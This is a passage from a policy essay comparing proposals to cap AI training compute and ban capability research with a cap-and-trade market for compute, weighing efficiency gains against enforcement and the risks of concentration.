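The first two rows differ by only about a year, so induced innovation is a small part of the problem. The 13-month figure comes from Forethought and applies to much smaller training runs, so it is a rough guide at best.

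Lowering the cap each year would work only for a while. If efficiency tripled each year, the cap would have to fall from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years to keep limiting capabilities to the same level. Governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict the research too. Besides steady progress, they worry about sudden jumps, such as the transformer, and about entirely new kinds of AI that need far less compute. The ban would cover research toward more capable general models but allow specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training runs used only permitted methods. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary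 skills.

Such a ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips. Monitors can count data centres, but an idea can spread in a conversation, and many chip-saving methods took very little compute to develop. A tighter cap on training also makes a secret discovery more valuable to whoever breaks the rules. AI that can do research would weaken the ban further, because a developer would no longer need many skilled people. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want to stop before such AI exists. They admit that their agreement still lacks political support.

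### Cap-and-trade for compute

Bornstein and Bedi propose a cap-and-trade system for AI, modelled on markets for pollution permits, to cut emissions and make AI cheaper for universities and small companies. A company that used less compute than its allowance could sell the rest to one that used more, so efficient developers would earn money and less efficient ones would pay. Bornstein and Bedi want this incentive to save compute, which Scher and colleagues fear.

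Existing pollution schemes hand out allowances in two main ways. Under grandfathering, a company gets a fraction of what it used in the past, and the fraction shrinks over time. Under benchmarking, the allowance depends on how much the company produces. If a similar scheme for AI set a benchmark of 90 units of compute per million answers, a company that produced 10 million answers would get 900 units. If it needed only 700, it could sell the other 200. Benchmarking rewards efficiency but lets total compute rise with output, so it would not work as a safety cap.

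Bornstein and Bedi cite DeepSeek as evidence that pressure on compute leads to efficiency, and suggest that pressure much milder than the US controls would be enough. DeepSeek is a weak example, because there is little sign that the controls caused its largest savings. A permit price would at least reward every saving of compute, whatever the developer's reasons, and would also apply to companies with plenty of chips.

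The two proposals conflict because they are meant to prevent different harms. A permit market for pollution works well because the pollution itself does the harm, so a factory that makes the same steel with fewer emissions does less damage. With dangerous AI, the harm comes from what a model can do, and compute is only a convenient way to measure and limit that. A developer that builds the same dangerous model with a tenth of the compute hasn't made it less dangerous, and the compute saved is enough for nine other developers to build one too.

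Bornstein and Bedi see safety benefits in wider access, because they worry that a few companies could gain unchecked power over the most advanced AI. Scher and colleagues worry that any developer, large or small, could lose control of it. Efficiency research lets more developers build advanced models, which reduces the danger of concentrated power but increases the danger that a developer loses control.
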